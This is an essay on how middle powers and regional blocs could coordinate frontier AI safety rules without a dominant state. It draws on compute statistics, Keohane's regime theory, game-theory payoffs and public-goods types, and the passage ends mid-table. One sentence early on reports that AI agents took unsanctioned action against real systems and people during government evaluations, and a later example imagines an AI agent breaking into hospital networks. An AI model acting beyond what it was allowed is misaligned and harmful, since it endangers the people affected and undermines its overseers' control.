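# Frontier AI safety coordination without a hegemon: how middle powers and regional blocs can shape the rules

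## Frontier AI in a world without a dominant power

Frontier AI safety coordination is the effort by states to agree on common rules for the most capable AI systems in order to prevent serious harm at home or across borders. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these systems, but neither government imposes common safety rules on other countries or offers to back rules that others write. The practical question for officials in Nairobi, Seoul or Brussels is who could make common rules without a dominant power to impose them.

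### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. These models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising a medical file. Because the most capable models change every few months, legislators look for a fixed criterion. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 uses the amount of computation in training. Its definition covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

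A hegemon is a state that is strong enough to set and enforce international rules and willing to do so. In a multipolar order, several states or blocs hold significant power and none dominates. A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge on one issue. It can include treaties, technical standards and settled habits such as reporting accidents. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued that states can maintain a regime without a hegemon.

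"Great power" here refers only to the United States and China. Scholars of international relations have never settled on a definition of "middle power". Writers on AI often reserve the term for the most advanced economies outside the two great powers, but that leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found in their sample. Schwab and colleagues instead define a middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it some leverage over how others' models are used. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though both companies' estimated compute falls below California's threshold. For the purpose of making rules, a middle power is a state that cannot match the great powers in AI but has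 assets or diplomatic weight that others need.

The safety rules under discussion mostly concern compute, evaluation and incidents. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. A compute rule might require a developer to notify a government of any training run above a set size, or require a data-centre operator to know who its largest customers are. An evaluation rule requires structured testing of what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold and whether it acts against instructions. An incident-reporting rule requires someone, usually the developer or the company using the model, to tell an authority when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. These categories can overlap, because an evaluation can itself produce an incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against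 real systems and people on nineteen occasions across ten evaluation runs.

### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

American companies make most of the leading models, but the Chinese company Moonshot has come close. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's model 55 points on its index when it launched in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, while its Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which was the leading model at the start of December.

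Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means Moonshot has published its trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models trail closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each model's score on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both measures compare only public releases, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag is still useful for planning. If it persists, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed American model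 could be free to download a few months later, and governments would have no way to recall the copies once thousands of people had them.

Slightly more countries compete below the top. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, counted 59 American models for 2025, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. An earlier count, which The Next Web (2026) took from Stanford's AI Index, had 50 American models and 30 Chinese. The totals change as compilers add models, but the ranking stays the same. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and the Korean models are not on par with the best American and Chinese ones.

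Computing power is more lopsided than model quality. Estimates differ according to what they count. The customs-based figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* track the country where chips ended up, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers the companies that own them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel instead cited the performance of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

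| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by the country where it ended up | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of the 500 largest AI supercomputers | Published July 2026 | About 75% | About 15% |
| AI compute by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |

The supercomputer figures match an estimate that Epoch AI dates to May 2025, so they were probably more than a year old when the panel published them. The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip, by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's total compute. Including these chips narrows the gap with the American cloud companies, but a large gap remains. Domestic production is not about to close it either, since Epoch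 AI expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Investment follows the same pattern. Private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding, so the comparison overstates the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union's largest public effort to build computing centres, its AI "gigafactories" programme, is nominally worth €30 billion over several years, but the EU still has to attract two-thirds of that from private investors. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach American spending dollar for dollar, which is hard to dispute given these figures.

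### Is frontier AI bipolar or multipolar?

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier AI models, according to a chart that Poleg drew from Epoch AI's database, with data to August 2026. Diplomats often describe the world as multipolar, but frontier AI is not. Russia's president met the American and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen in November 2026, but Russia has no comparable place in AI.

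Model development at the frontier is better described as bipolar than unipolar, although the two poles are not equal. The United States has 72% of AI compute, against about 10% for its one serious pursuer, and a far larger pool of private capital. For some purposes, it could be described as the single pole. For a safety rule, however, the most important consideration is where a dangerous model could come from, and a country whose best downloadable model is three months behind the public frontier is plainly a possible source.

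Companies also hold power over frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), so the order is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud providers. An official who wants to influence frontier development therefore has to deal with two governments, a handful of developers and the few companies that rent them computing hardware.

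Further down the supply chain, power is spread more widely. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 positions across 47 countries and territories. Some of these positions are chokepoints, which others depend on and cannot quickly replace. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor its operations in a country give that country's government control by themselves. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of these involves production or operations on Swiss soil. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four.

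The great powers dominate frontier model development, while many other states supply components, host data centres and buy the finished products. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Such dependence limits what middle powers can demand, but it also gives them a reason to act together, since none of them can bargain its way out alone.

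### Why two poles leave no hegemon

The United States uses its power to shape other countries' access to AI. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. In November the US government moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). These rules govern who may have the technology. They do not cover how developers in any country should test a model or when they should report an accident, so a state that obeys them is no better protected against a model that goes wrong.

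Even this power has limits against China. Export controls have slowed the growth of Chinese compute, but they have not stopped Moonshot from releasing a near-frontier model, and they give Washington no say over the model's safeguards. China has less to withhold from the United States and cannot make American companies follow Chinese rules. It is building its own institutions, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to found its World AI Cooperation Organization. Washington leads Pax Silica, a separate supply-chain grouping with 24 signatories. Kazakhstan has joined both. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter saying that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The draft was undated and may never have been sent, but Brookings points out that the wording could cover a middle-power project with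 no connection to Beijing.

Hegemony also requires a willingness to lead, and the American position on that is fairly clear. President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on November 19, 2026 that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as then saying "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's headline has "robust regulations" instead. Opposition to "robust" regulation would also cover strict domestic law, whereas "globalist" suggests rules from abroad. On either wording, Washington is not offering to write binding international safety rules or to accept anyone else's.

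Its domestic policy leans the same way. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues observe that it does not mention testing directly, so it is unclear what officials would do with the 30 days. In September Trump and a group of company leaders signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described the accord as self-policing. American developers are still subject to some law, such as California's statute, but only the federal government can speak for the United States abroad, and it has chosen voluntary measures.

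### Three aims that call for different rules

Much of the disagreement about what middle powers can achieve comes from conflating three aims: influencing how companies develop frontier models, setting conditions for the use of those models at home, and preparing for harm.

Influencing development is the hardest, because it means changing what a developer does during training and before release, and the developer is in someone else's jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues write that middle powers must govern models built by companies they "cannot license or tax". In their survey of twenty jurisdictions, only the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument they describe at length, thinks that even the EU's attempt has faltered. The EU has repeatedly delayed implementing its AI Act, and enforcing it against American developers is politically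 fragile. Leicht concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how people and companies use AI models.

Conditions for use are easier to impose. A government can decide, without anyone else's consent, what a hospital may buy, what a bank must check before it lets an AI agent move money, and which uses are illegal. The weakness of relying only on these conditions is that developers fix a model's capabilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them. For example, Schwab and colleagues note that whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, yet the images can appear in any country the model reaches. Existing law mostly applies after training. In the countries they studied, prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and only 22% of all the provisions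 they recorded are in binding law.

Conditions for use can sometimes affect how a model is developed, though the evidence is divided. One view in the literature that Schwab and colleagues review is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, so complying with a strict market's rules costs little and their effect is easily confined to that market. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and because maintaining a different model for each market is costly, companies that sign the code would apply it worldwide. Both views can be true of different rules. Having to file a risk assessment in Brussels changes little in California, but a requirement to remove a capability before sale might change the model for everyone.

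Preparing for harm requires the least cooperation from developers and the great powers. A government can name the authority to contact first in an incident, decide who may disconnect a failing system from a hospital or an electricity grid, and arrange in advance to warn its neighbours. The need is growing. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Preparation does not make a model safer, but it works whether the model came from the United States or China, and whether or not either government ever agrees to a common rule.

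## Why states can cooperate without a dominant power

A government can prepare for AI accidents alone, but a common rule works only if other governments follow it. The most prominent American theory of international economic relations in the 1970s and 1980s implied that governments would struggle to keep such commitments unless one state dominated. If the theory is right and applies to AI, officials outside Washington and Beijing should focus on domestic preparation and expect little from common rules.

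### Hegemonic stability theory

According to hegemonic stability theory, the world economy is most open and stable when a single state is strong enough to manage it. The economist Charles Kindleberger first made this argument in a 1973 history of the Great Depression. According to *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), Kindleberger noticed that the world economy was fairly stable when Britain led it in the late nineteenth century and again when the United States led it after 1945. Between the wars, Britain was willing to lead but no longer able, the United States was able but unwilling, and the system broke down.

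Kindleberger assigned the leading state three expensive roles: keeping its market open to imports, lending long-term when others stopped, and providing emergency finance in a crisis. The resulting stability is a public good, because countries that have not paid for it cannot be excluded and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Small and medium-sized states are tempted to free-ride because each expects its own contribution to make little difference. Only a dominant state gains enough to pay for stability by itself. Safety testing could work the same way. If one government tested every frontier model and published its findings, other countries would benefit whether or not they had helped to pay.

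In a less benevolent version of the theory, the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that powerful states build an international order for their own benefit, and that rising states try to change it once they expect to gain more than they would lose by doing so. Gilpin and Kindleberger disagreed about the hegemon's motives, but both expected instability as American power declined. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, observed that both versions also rest on the assumption that states cannot act collectively without the hegemon.

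The instability was milder than the theory's supporters had feared. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, found that the American share of output in the OECD, a group of industrialised countries, fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970. World trade still grew faster than the world economy. This is evidence against the theory, but it is not decisive, because the American share then stayed near 40% until 1986. The United States was less dominant but still by far the largest economy, so these years did not test how the world would manage without a dominant power.

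Kindleberger's worry has returned in discussions of finance. *The ‘reverse Kindleberger Trap’*, a commentary from the Mexican university UDLAP, describes a United States that can still stabilise the system but may be unwilling to, and a China that has the ambition but not the means. Similarly, the United States has the leverage to lead on AI safety but not the will.

### Keohane's theory of regimes

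Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, argued that hegemonic stability theory covers only the supply of regimes. It may explain why a powerful state finds them easy to provide, but not why anyone wants them. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, developed this into a full theory of why selfish governments would create and obey common rules. He accepted his realist opponents' premises that states pursue their own interests and that no authority stands above them, but tried to show that their pessimism about cooperation does not follow.

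He first distinguished cooperation from harmony. Under harmony, each government's preferred policy already suits the others, so none has to change. Governments cooperate when they adjust policies that would otherwise clash. Two states with conflicting interests may therefore still be able to cooperate, and without the conflict they would have no need to.

Keohane then explained why governments often miss deals that would benefit all of them, using an example based on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to move its drying indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry could offer it $15,000 to stop, and both would come out ahead. Coase's result requires clear legal liability, full information and free bargaining,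 and world politics has none of these. Sovereignty also puts the burden on the victim, just as a law allowing the pollution puts it on the laundry. A country harmed by a foreign AI model usually has to either persuade the developer's government to act or pay for its own protection.

In Keohane's theory, states with shared interests want regimes partly because regimes make agreements easier to negotiate. When states have a standing forum and agreed principles, their negotiators don't have to start again on each new issue, so each takes less work than it would alone. Governments that had agreed on what counts as an AI incident, for instance, could reuse the definition when they negotiated emergency warnings or rules for hospitals. A standing forum also brings several issues before the same officials, who can then trade a concession on one for a gain on another.

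Regimes also supply information. Keohane borrowed the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one and so offer a low price for both. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. Governments similarly discount promises they cannot check. A regime gives them a standard for judging one another's conduct and often a secretariat that reports to all members. Keohane concluded that openness can help a government in negotiation, because outsiders can see whether it intends to keep its promises. A middle power that publishes its test methods and admits its own failures may find partners more easily than a secretive state with better laboratories.

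Information does not solve every problem of cooperation. Agreements can make members careless, as insurance can make property owners careless. A government that relies on its neighbour's model tests may stop doing its own. Keohane also warned that weak states may be the most eager to join schemes for sharing research, because they have much to gain and little to contribute, and that such schemes fail without strong states. A coalition would have this problem if it had many eager members but none able to test a model.

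The last part of the theory concerns reputation. Keohane had little confidence in formal punishment. When he wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade regime, had used its retaliation procedure only once, without effect. Punishing a rule-breaker burdens the government that does it, so each government would rather leave it to someone else. A bad reputation, by contrast, hurts only the government that earned it. Others offer it worse terms in later negotiations, perhaps on a different subject. A government may therefore obey a rule even when it would gain on that issue by breaking it. Keohane noted that this works only if other governments can see the breach and are still able to respond.

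Under the theory, a regime will not necessarily be good for the world. Keohane insisted that members can design one to shift burdens onto outsiders, and African governments should keep that risk in mind when richer countries draft AI rules without them.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. Suppose two governments agree that developers on their territory will finish a set of safety tests before releasing a model. Testing takes time, so a government can give its own companies an advantage by quietly letting them skip it. The payoffs to each government in each round are:

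- R = 3, the reward when both governments enforce the tests;
- T = 5, the temptation, which a government receives when it cheats while the other complies;
- P = 1, the punishment when neither enforces the tests;
- S = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for a government that complies while the other cheats.

If the governments play once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

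Repetition changes the calculation because a government that cheats now can lose cooperation later. How much that matters depends on δ (delta), the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. It ranges from 0 to 1 and combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. A government that values a benefit next round at 95% of the same benefit now, and sees a 90% chance that the agreement will survive that long, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86.

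Suppose each government complies until it discovers cheating and then never complies again. Let m be the number of rounds for which a cheat collects T before the other government finds out. A government that always keeps the agreement receives R in every round, for a total value of R/(1 − δ). A government that cheats receives T for m rounds and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δᵐ) + Pδᵐ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

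R ≥ T(1 − δᵐ) + Pδᵐ, or equivalently δᵐ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The illustrative payoffs in Keohane's book, 4, 3, 2 and 1, give the same result. δᵐ is the weight a government gives to the round in which the other side starts to retaliate, so cooperation holds if that round counts for at least half as much as the present. A government has to be more patient when defection takes longer to discover.

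| Rounds before discovery (m) | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds | Value of cheating if δ = 0.8 (keeping the agreement is worth 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 |

A government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 would keep the agreement if it expected a violation to be discovered within three rounds, but would break it if discovery took four. The speed of detection alone changes its decision, since its values and its opponent are the same in both cases.

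The length of a round depends on how fast the technology moves. If companies replace their leading models every three months, annual inspections may leave cheating undetected for four rounds. Inspecting every six months would reduce the required δ from 0.84 to 0.71. If inspections stayed annual and the pace of releases doubled, cheating could go undetected for eight rounds and the required δ would rise to 0.92. An inspection timetable that was adequate when negotiators signed the agreement can therefore become inadequate as releases speed up.

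States can make cooperation easier by speeding up the detection of cheating, even if they build no frontier models. A country that hosts data centres may be able to spot an undeclared training run, and a competent testing institute may notice that a newly released model lacks a safeguard its developer promised. Someone must then act on these findings, because a cheater still benefits if everyone can see the violation but nobody punishes it. Kenya could do little by itself to punish an American or Chinese company, but it could pass its evidence to larger governments and to the company's customers.

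One generous assumption in the model is that punishment is permanent, the harshest kind available. Real governments often forgive. If the other side withheld cooperation for only two rounds, the required δ with immediate discovery would rise from 0.50 to 0.62. Severe punishment is also risky because a single false alarm could end a useful agreement. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane describes the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on a milder strategy, "tit for tat", which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod found that it did well in a variety of settings, as long as players cared enough about the future.

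The model also covers only what happens after governments have agreed on terms. Fearon (1998) argues that bargaining over those terms is a separate obstacle. The prospect of a long relationship makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because it may have to live with them for years. Faster detection also makes cheating less attractive, but without requiring the parties to commit for longer.

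### Relative gains

The best-known realist objection is that governments care about who gains more. Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* that a state may reject a deal that benefits it if the deal would benefit its partner more, because the partner could later use that advantage against it. Keohane had acknowledged that governments sometimes behave this way, but his main argument assumes that each judges outcomes by its own welfare. Webb and Krasner similarly complained that debate about hegemony had concentrated on absolute gains and neglected security.

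If a government in the same game counts its lead over its rival as heavily as its own payoff, cheating a compliant partner is worth 10 instead of 5, because the five-point lead is added to the original payoff. The required δ rises from 0.50 to 0.78 if discovery takes one round, and from 0.84 to 0.94 if it takes four. Cooperation remains possible in theory, but only for governments that are very patient or very well informed about each other.

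The objection is strong for the United States and China. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) argues that when states see AI as a source of competitive advantage, they trust each other less, and that this is particularly true of these two. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls had damaged the prospects for cooperation. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) suggests that zero-sum thinking may apply less to civilian AI than to military AI. This offers little reassurance about frontier AI, because a model that writes software for a bank may also help an army find flaws in an enemy's network.

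The objection has less force elsewhere. Keohane later complained that John Mearsheimer's realism failed to specify the conditions under which its generalisations hold. History suggests that one condition is who the partner is. Webb and Krasner note that the United States let Western Europe and Japan depart from free trade after the war to keep them in its sphere of influence. It could tolerate its allies' gains because it was worried about the Soviet Union. South Korea and Canada may compete for data centres, but neither has much reason to fear that the other will turn a better safety record into a military threat.

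Cooperation also depends on what a rule covers. A warning about a faulty safeguard helps everyone who receives it and barely alters the ranking of AI powers. A ceiling on training compute could freeze that ranking, which China, with far less compute, would view differently from the United States. Governments worried about relative gains should find it easier to start by sharing warnings.

### Regimes created under American dominance

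The economic regimes Keohane studied mostly began under American dominance and lasted beyond its peak. He argued that states could create regimes without a hegemon if their shared interests were strong enough, but he did not say that the post-war regimes began that way. His evidence is therefore better on how regimes survive than on how they begin, which makes his theory awkward to apply to AI.

A regime is easier to maintain than to create. Once officials have met for years, exchanged documents and learned whom to trust, even an imperfect regime is useful to them and hard to replace. Keohane drew a parallel with the economist Oliver Williamson's model of firms in a concentrated industry. The firms can settle into a pattern of high or low cooperation, and moving them into the high-cooperation pattern takes far better conditions than keeping them there. Governments have yet to reach that pattern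 on frontier AI.

Keohane thought that a severe crisis could push states to create a regime without a hegemon's help. His example was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in the 1970s to share supplies in an emergency. But he also explained the agency partly by its expected benefits for American-centred alliances, which makes it weaker evidence for cooperation without a hegemon. If the United States was still as dominant in 1986 as Webb and Krasner's figures suggest, the survival of its trade and monetary regimes does not show that regimes can last without a hegemon either.

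The doubt is a good reason for modesty about large new AI institutions, but a weaker reason not to build on old ones, which is how Keohane thought most regimes arose. They already provide meeting places, staff and some agreed principles on AI, though states have not always acted on those principles. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. By early 2024, according to Roberts and colleagues, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice.

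### Whether an AI race is a repeated game

Repeated-game arguments assume that the players will meet again on roughly similar terms. A race to build much more powerful AI might break that assumption. If one side gained a lasting lead, its rival might no longer be able to punish it for cheating.

In the model, this reduces δ. A perfectly patient government that sees a 20% chance each quarter of the game ending has a δ of 0.8, so a year's delay in detection is too long for cooperation to hold. At 50%, cooperation would hold only if detection took no more than one quarter. The prize for winning, T, might also be far larger than 5. If T were 50, the required δ would be 0.96 even with immediate detection, which leaves almost no room for impatience or doubt about the future.

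Expecting a long future does not always help cooperation either. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* studies repeated bargaining over a resource when the parties' strength changes over time. Its model predicts that a higher chance of meeting again leads to worse joint outcomes, because it makes a partner that is growing stronger harder to trust. A government that expects to fall behind in AI might prefer to act while it still has influence, and refuse an agreement that its rival could rewrite in two years.

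So far the race looks like a repeated game, since Moonshot's near-frontier model shows that American companies have not made their lead permanent. This is only somewhat reassuring, because laboratories may be further ahead than their public models show, and even a lead of a few months would matter more if AI made research much faster. If a single round could decide the race, governments could not rely on reciprocity and would need to detect and stop a breach before the violator benefited from it.

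This objection applies less to other states' dealings with each other. Korean and Nigerian officials who exchange incident warnings will probably still need each other's warnings next year, whichever company has the best model. Each warning is also useful when it arrives, so neither government has to wait long to benefit.

### Which of Keohane's conditions frontier AI meets

*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) lists shared interests, the importance of the future and the number of players as the main influences on cooperation. Keohane's *After Hegemony* adds that the players must be able to monitor one another and make each other's welfare depend on continued compliance.

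Of the conditions for cooperation, frontier AI comes closest to meeting the one that calls for few players. The United States and China have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading developers, and Roberts and colleagues thought in 2024 that agreement between those two and the EU might be enough to reduce the main risks. But with so few players, each has something close to a veto. If the United States or China stays out, the remaining states are mostly users of AI, and Tallberg and colleagues note that users are numerous, scattered and poorly resourced compared with producers.

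Governments share some interests in AI safety. None wants a freely downloadable model that helps criminals disable its hospitals, for example. But Roberts and colleagues found little consensus on policy, with the EU favouring new regulation, the United States a lighter touch, and China a mixture of industry self-discipline and targeted rules. Even the G7's members, all wealthy democracies, disagreed about which international instruments to develop. Governments are more likely to agree on a narrow rule about a specific harm than on a general approach to regulating AI.

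Frontier AI is hard to monitor. Developers train models on private premises and need not disclose what they have built until they release it. Even hardware is difficult to track, as the smuggling of chips into China shows. A government that signed a compute rule today would have little confidence that it could discover a breach within a few months.

States differ in their ability to retaliate. The United States can restrict China's access to chips, and members of a middle-power coalition can withhold benefits from one another, but few of those members could hurt either great power on their own. Governments also deal with each other on many other subjects, so reputation should matter. But those ties can also work against a coalition, as the draft American letter on Pax Silica membership showed.

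These conditions favour cooperation among states other than the United States and China over a reciprocal bargain between those two. The other states have less reason to fear one another's gains and more reason to expect their dealings to continue. They can also improve the condition that frontier AI meets worst by paying for inspectors, testers and incident investigators. The minimum coalition, meaning the number of these states that must take part before a rule is worth following, depends on what the rule requires.

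## Working out which states a rule needs

If a country stays out of an incident-warning network, the members lose its warnings but keep one another's. With a ceiling on training compute, developers in a country that stays out can build the model that the ceiling was meant to prevent. Officials should work out which problem they face before they invite anyone to negotiate, because it determines whom they have to persuade and how.

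### Barrett's five types of public good

In his book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into five types. These goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped to pay for them. The table condenses the version of his scheme reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI.

| Type | What supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is enforcement hard? |
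|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest country's effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Nuclear test bans, non-proliferation | Yes |
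| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers and for measuring time | No, once enough countries take part |

When a problem needs only a single best effort, one success serves everyone. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives the example of the two polio vaccines, which researchers in the United States developed for Americans and health workers now use worldwide. The drawback is that whoever makes the effort also chooses the problem. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only a tenth of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Similarly, an American laboratory might develop an excellent test of a model's safeguards in English and never try it in Hausa.

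Weakest-link goods often require money more than threats. Rich countries had all eliminated smallpox at home before the global eradication campaign began, but they still had to vaccinate their populations while it survived elsewhere. Some of the remaining countries could not afford to eliminate it. Foreign donors spent about $98 million on a campaign that, by Barrett's figures, saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet voluntary contributions only trickled in.

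Coordination is the easiest type. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to reduce accidents involving traffic from neighbouring countries, and nobody had to threaten it. Mutual restraint is much harder because it is usually a prisoner's dilemma.

A well-designed rule can turn a hard type of problem into an easier one. From the 1920s, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but they could not monitor the discharges. In the 1970s they instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which port inspectors could easily check. As more ports turned away ships without the tanks, owners had more reason to install them. By November 2003 the treaty that set this requirement covered almost 97% of the world's tonnage, and Barrett describes compliance as perfect.

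### Classifying the three AI rules

Incident reporting seems to be an aggregate effort when members learn a little more about how AI systems fail from each additional report, but it is closer to a weakest link when a failure moves fast. During the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, Chinese authorities kept early cases secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. An AI agent that breaks into hospital networks could likewise spread from whichever country is slowest to notice or admit it.

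Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, discuss intermediate types of goods that fit this case better. Their examples include the control of computer viruses. With one type, the "weaker-link" good, the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. If incident reporting is a weaker-link good, willing states can start without the rest, but they should spend some of their budget helping countries that cannot yet detect incidents.

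Evaluation standards combine several types. Inventing a good test is a single best effort, agreeing on how to report the results is coordination, and getting developers to delay a release when a model fails is mutual restraint. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the joint development of assessment standards as an aggregate effort, because developers might move to places with lighter rules if too few states take part. That worry makes sense if the standard places a heavy burden on developers, but it hardly applies to a common format for test results. An official who classifies the whole standard as coordination will probably forget to plan for enforcement.

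Even the single best effort may not reach everyone, and middle powers cannot assume that the country with the best tests will publish them. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some evaluation methods require advanced AI, so a government that shares them may also help a rival improve its models.

A limit on training compute is mainly a form of mutual restraint. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for one of four institutions that compute rules could support. The value of partial participation is more debatable. Restraining half of frontier training is useful if the danger rises steadily with the total amount, but may achieve very little if a single training run could produce a catastrophic model. In that second case, the limit is effectively a weakest-link good. Governments disagree about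 the danger, so they may also disagree about how to classify the limit.

Choosing a compute threshold is a smaller problem than getting governments to comply with it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with a capability test, as an international reference point. Governments could solve the coordination problem of agreeing on that threshold and still face a prisoner's dilemma over who stays below it.

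### The minimum coalition

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even when nobody else does. They may resent the free-riders, who gain more, but they are still better off than if nobody had cooperated.

Suppose each member pays a cost c to follow a rule, and each member's compliance gives every member, including itself, a benefit b. In a coalition of k members, each receives k × b and pays c. Its net gain is therefore

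kb − c,

which is positive when k > c/b. The minimum coalition is the first whole number above c/b. If b were larger than c, a state would follow the rule alone and would not need a coalition.

In one invented case, states exchange incident reports, which costs little. In another, they delay releases for joint testing, which costs ten times as much.

| | Invented case 1: reporting | Invented case 2: testing |
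|---|---|---|
| Cost to each member (c) | 1 | 10 |
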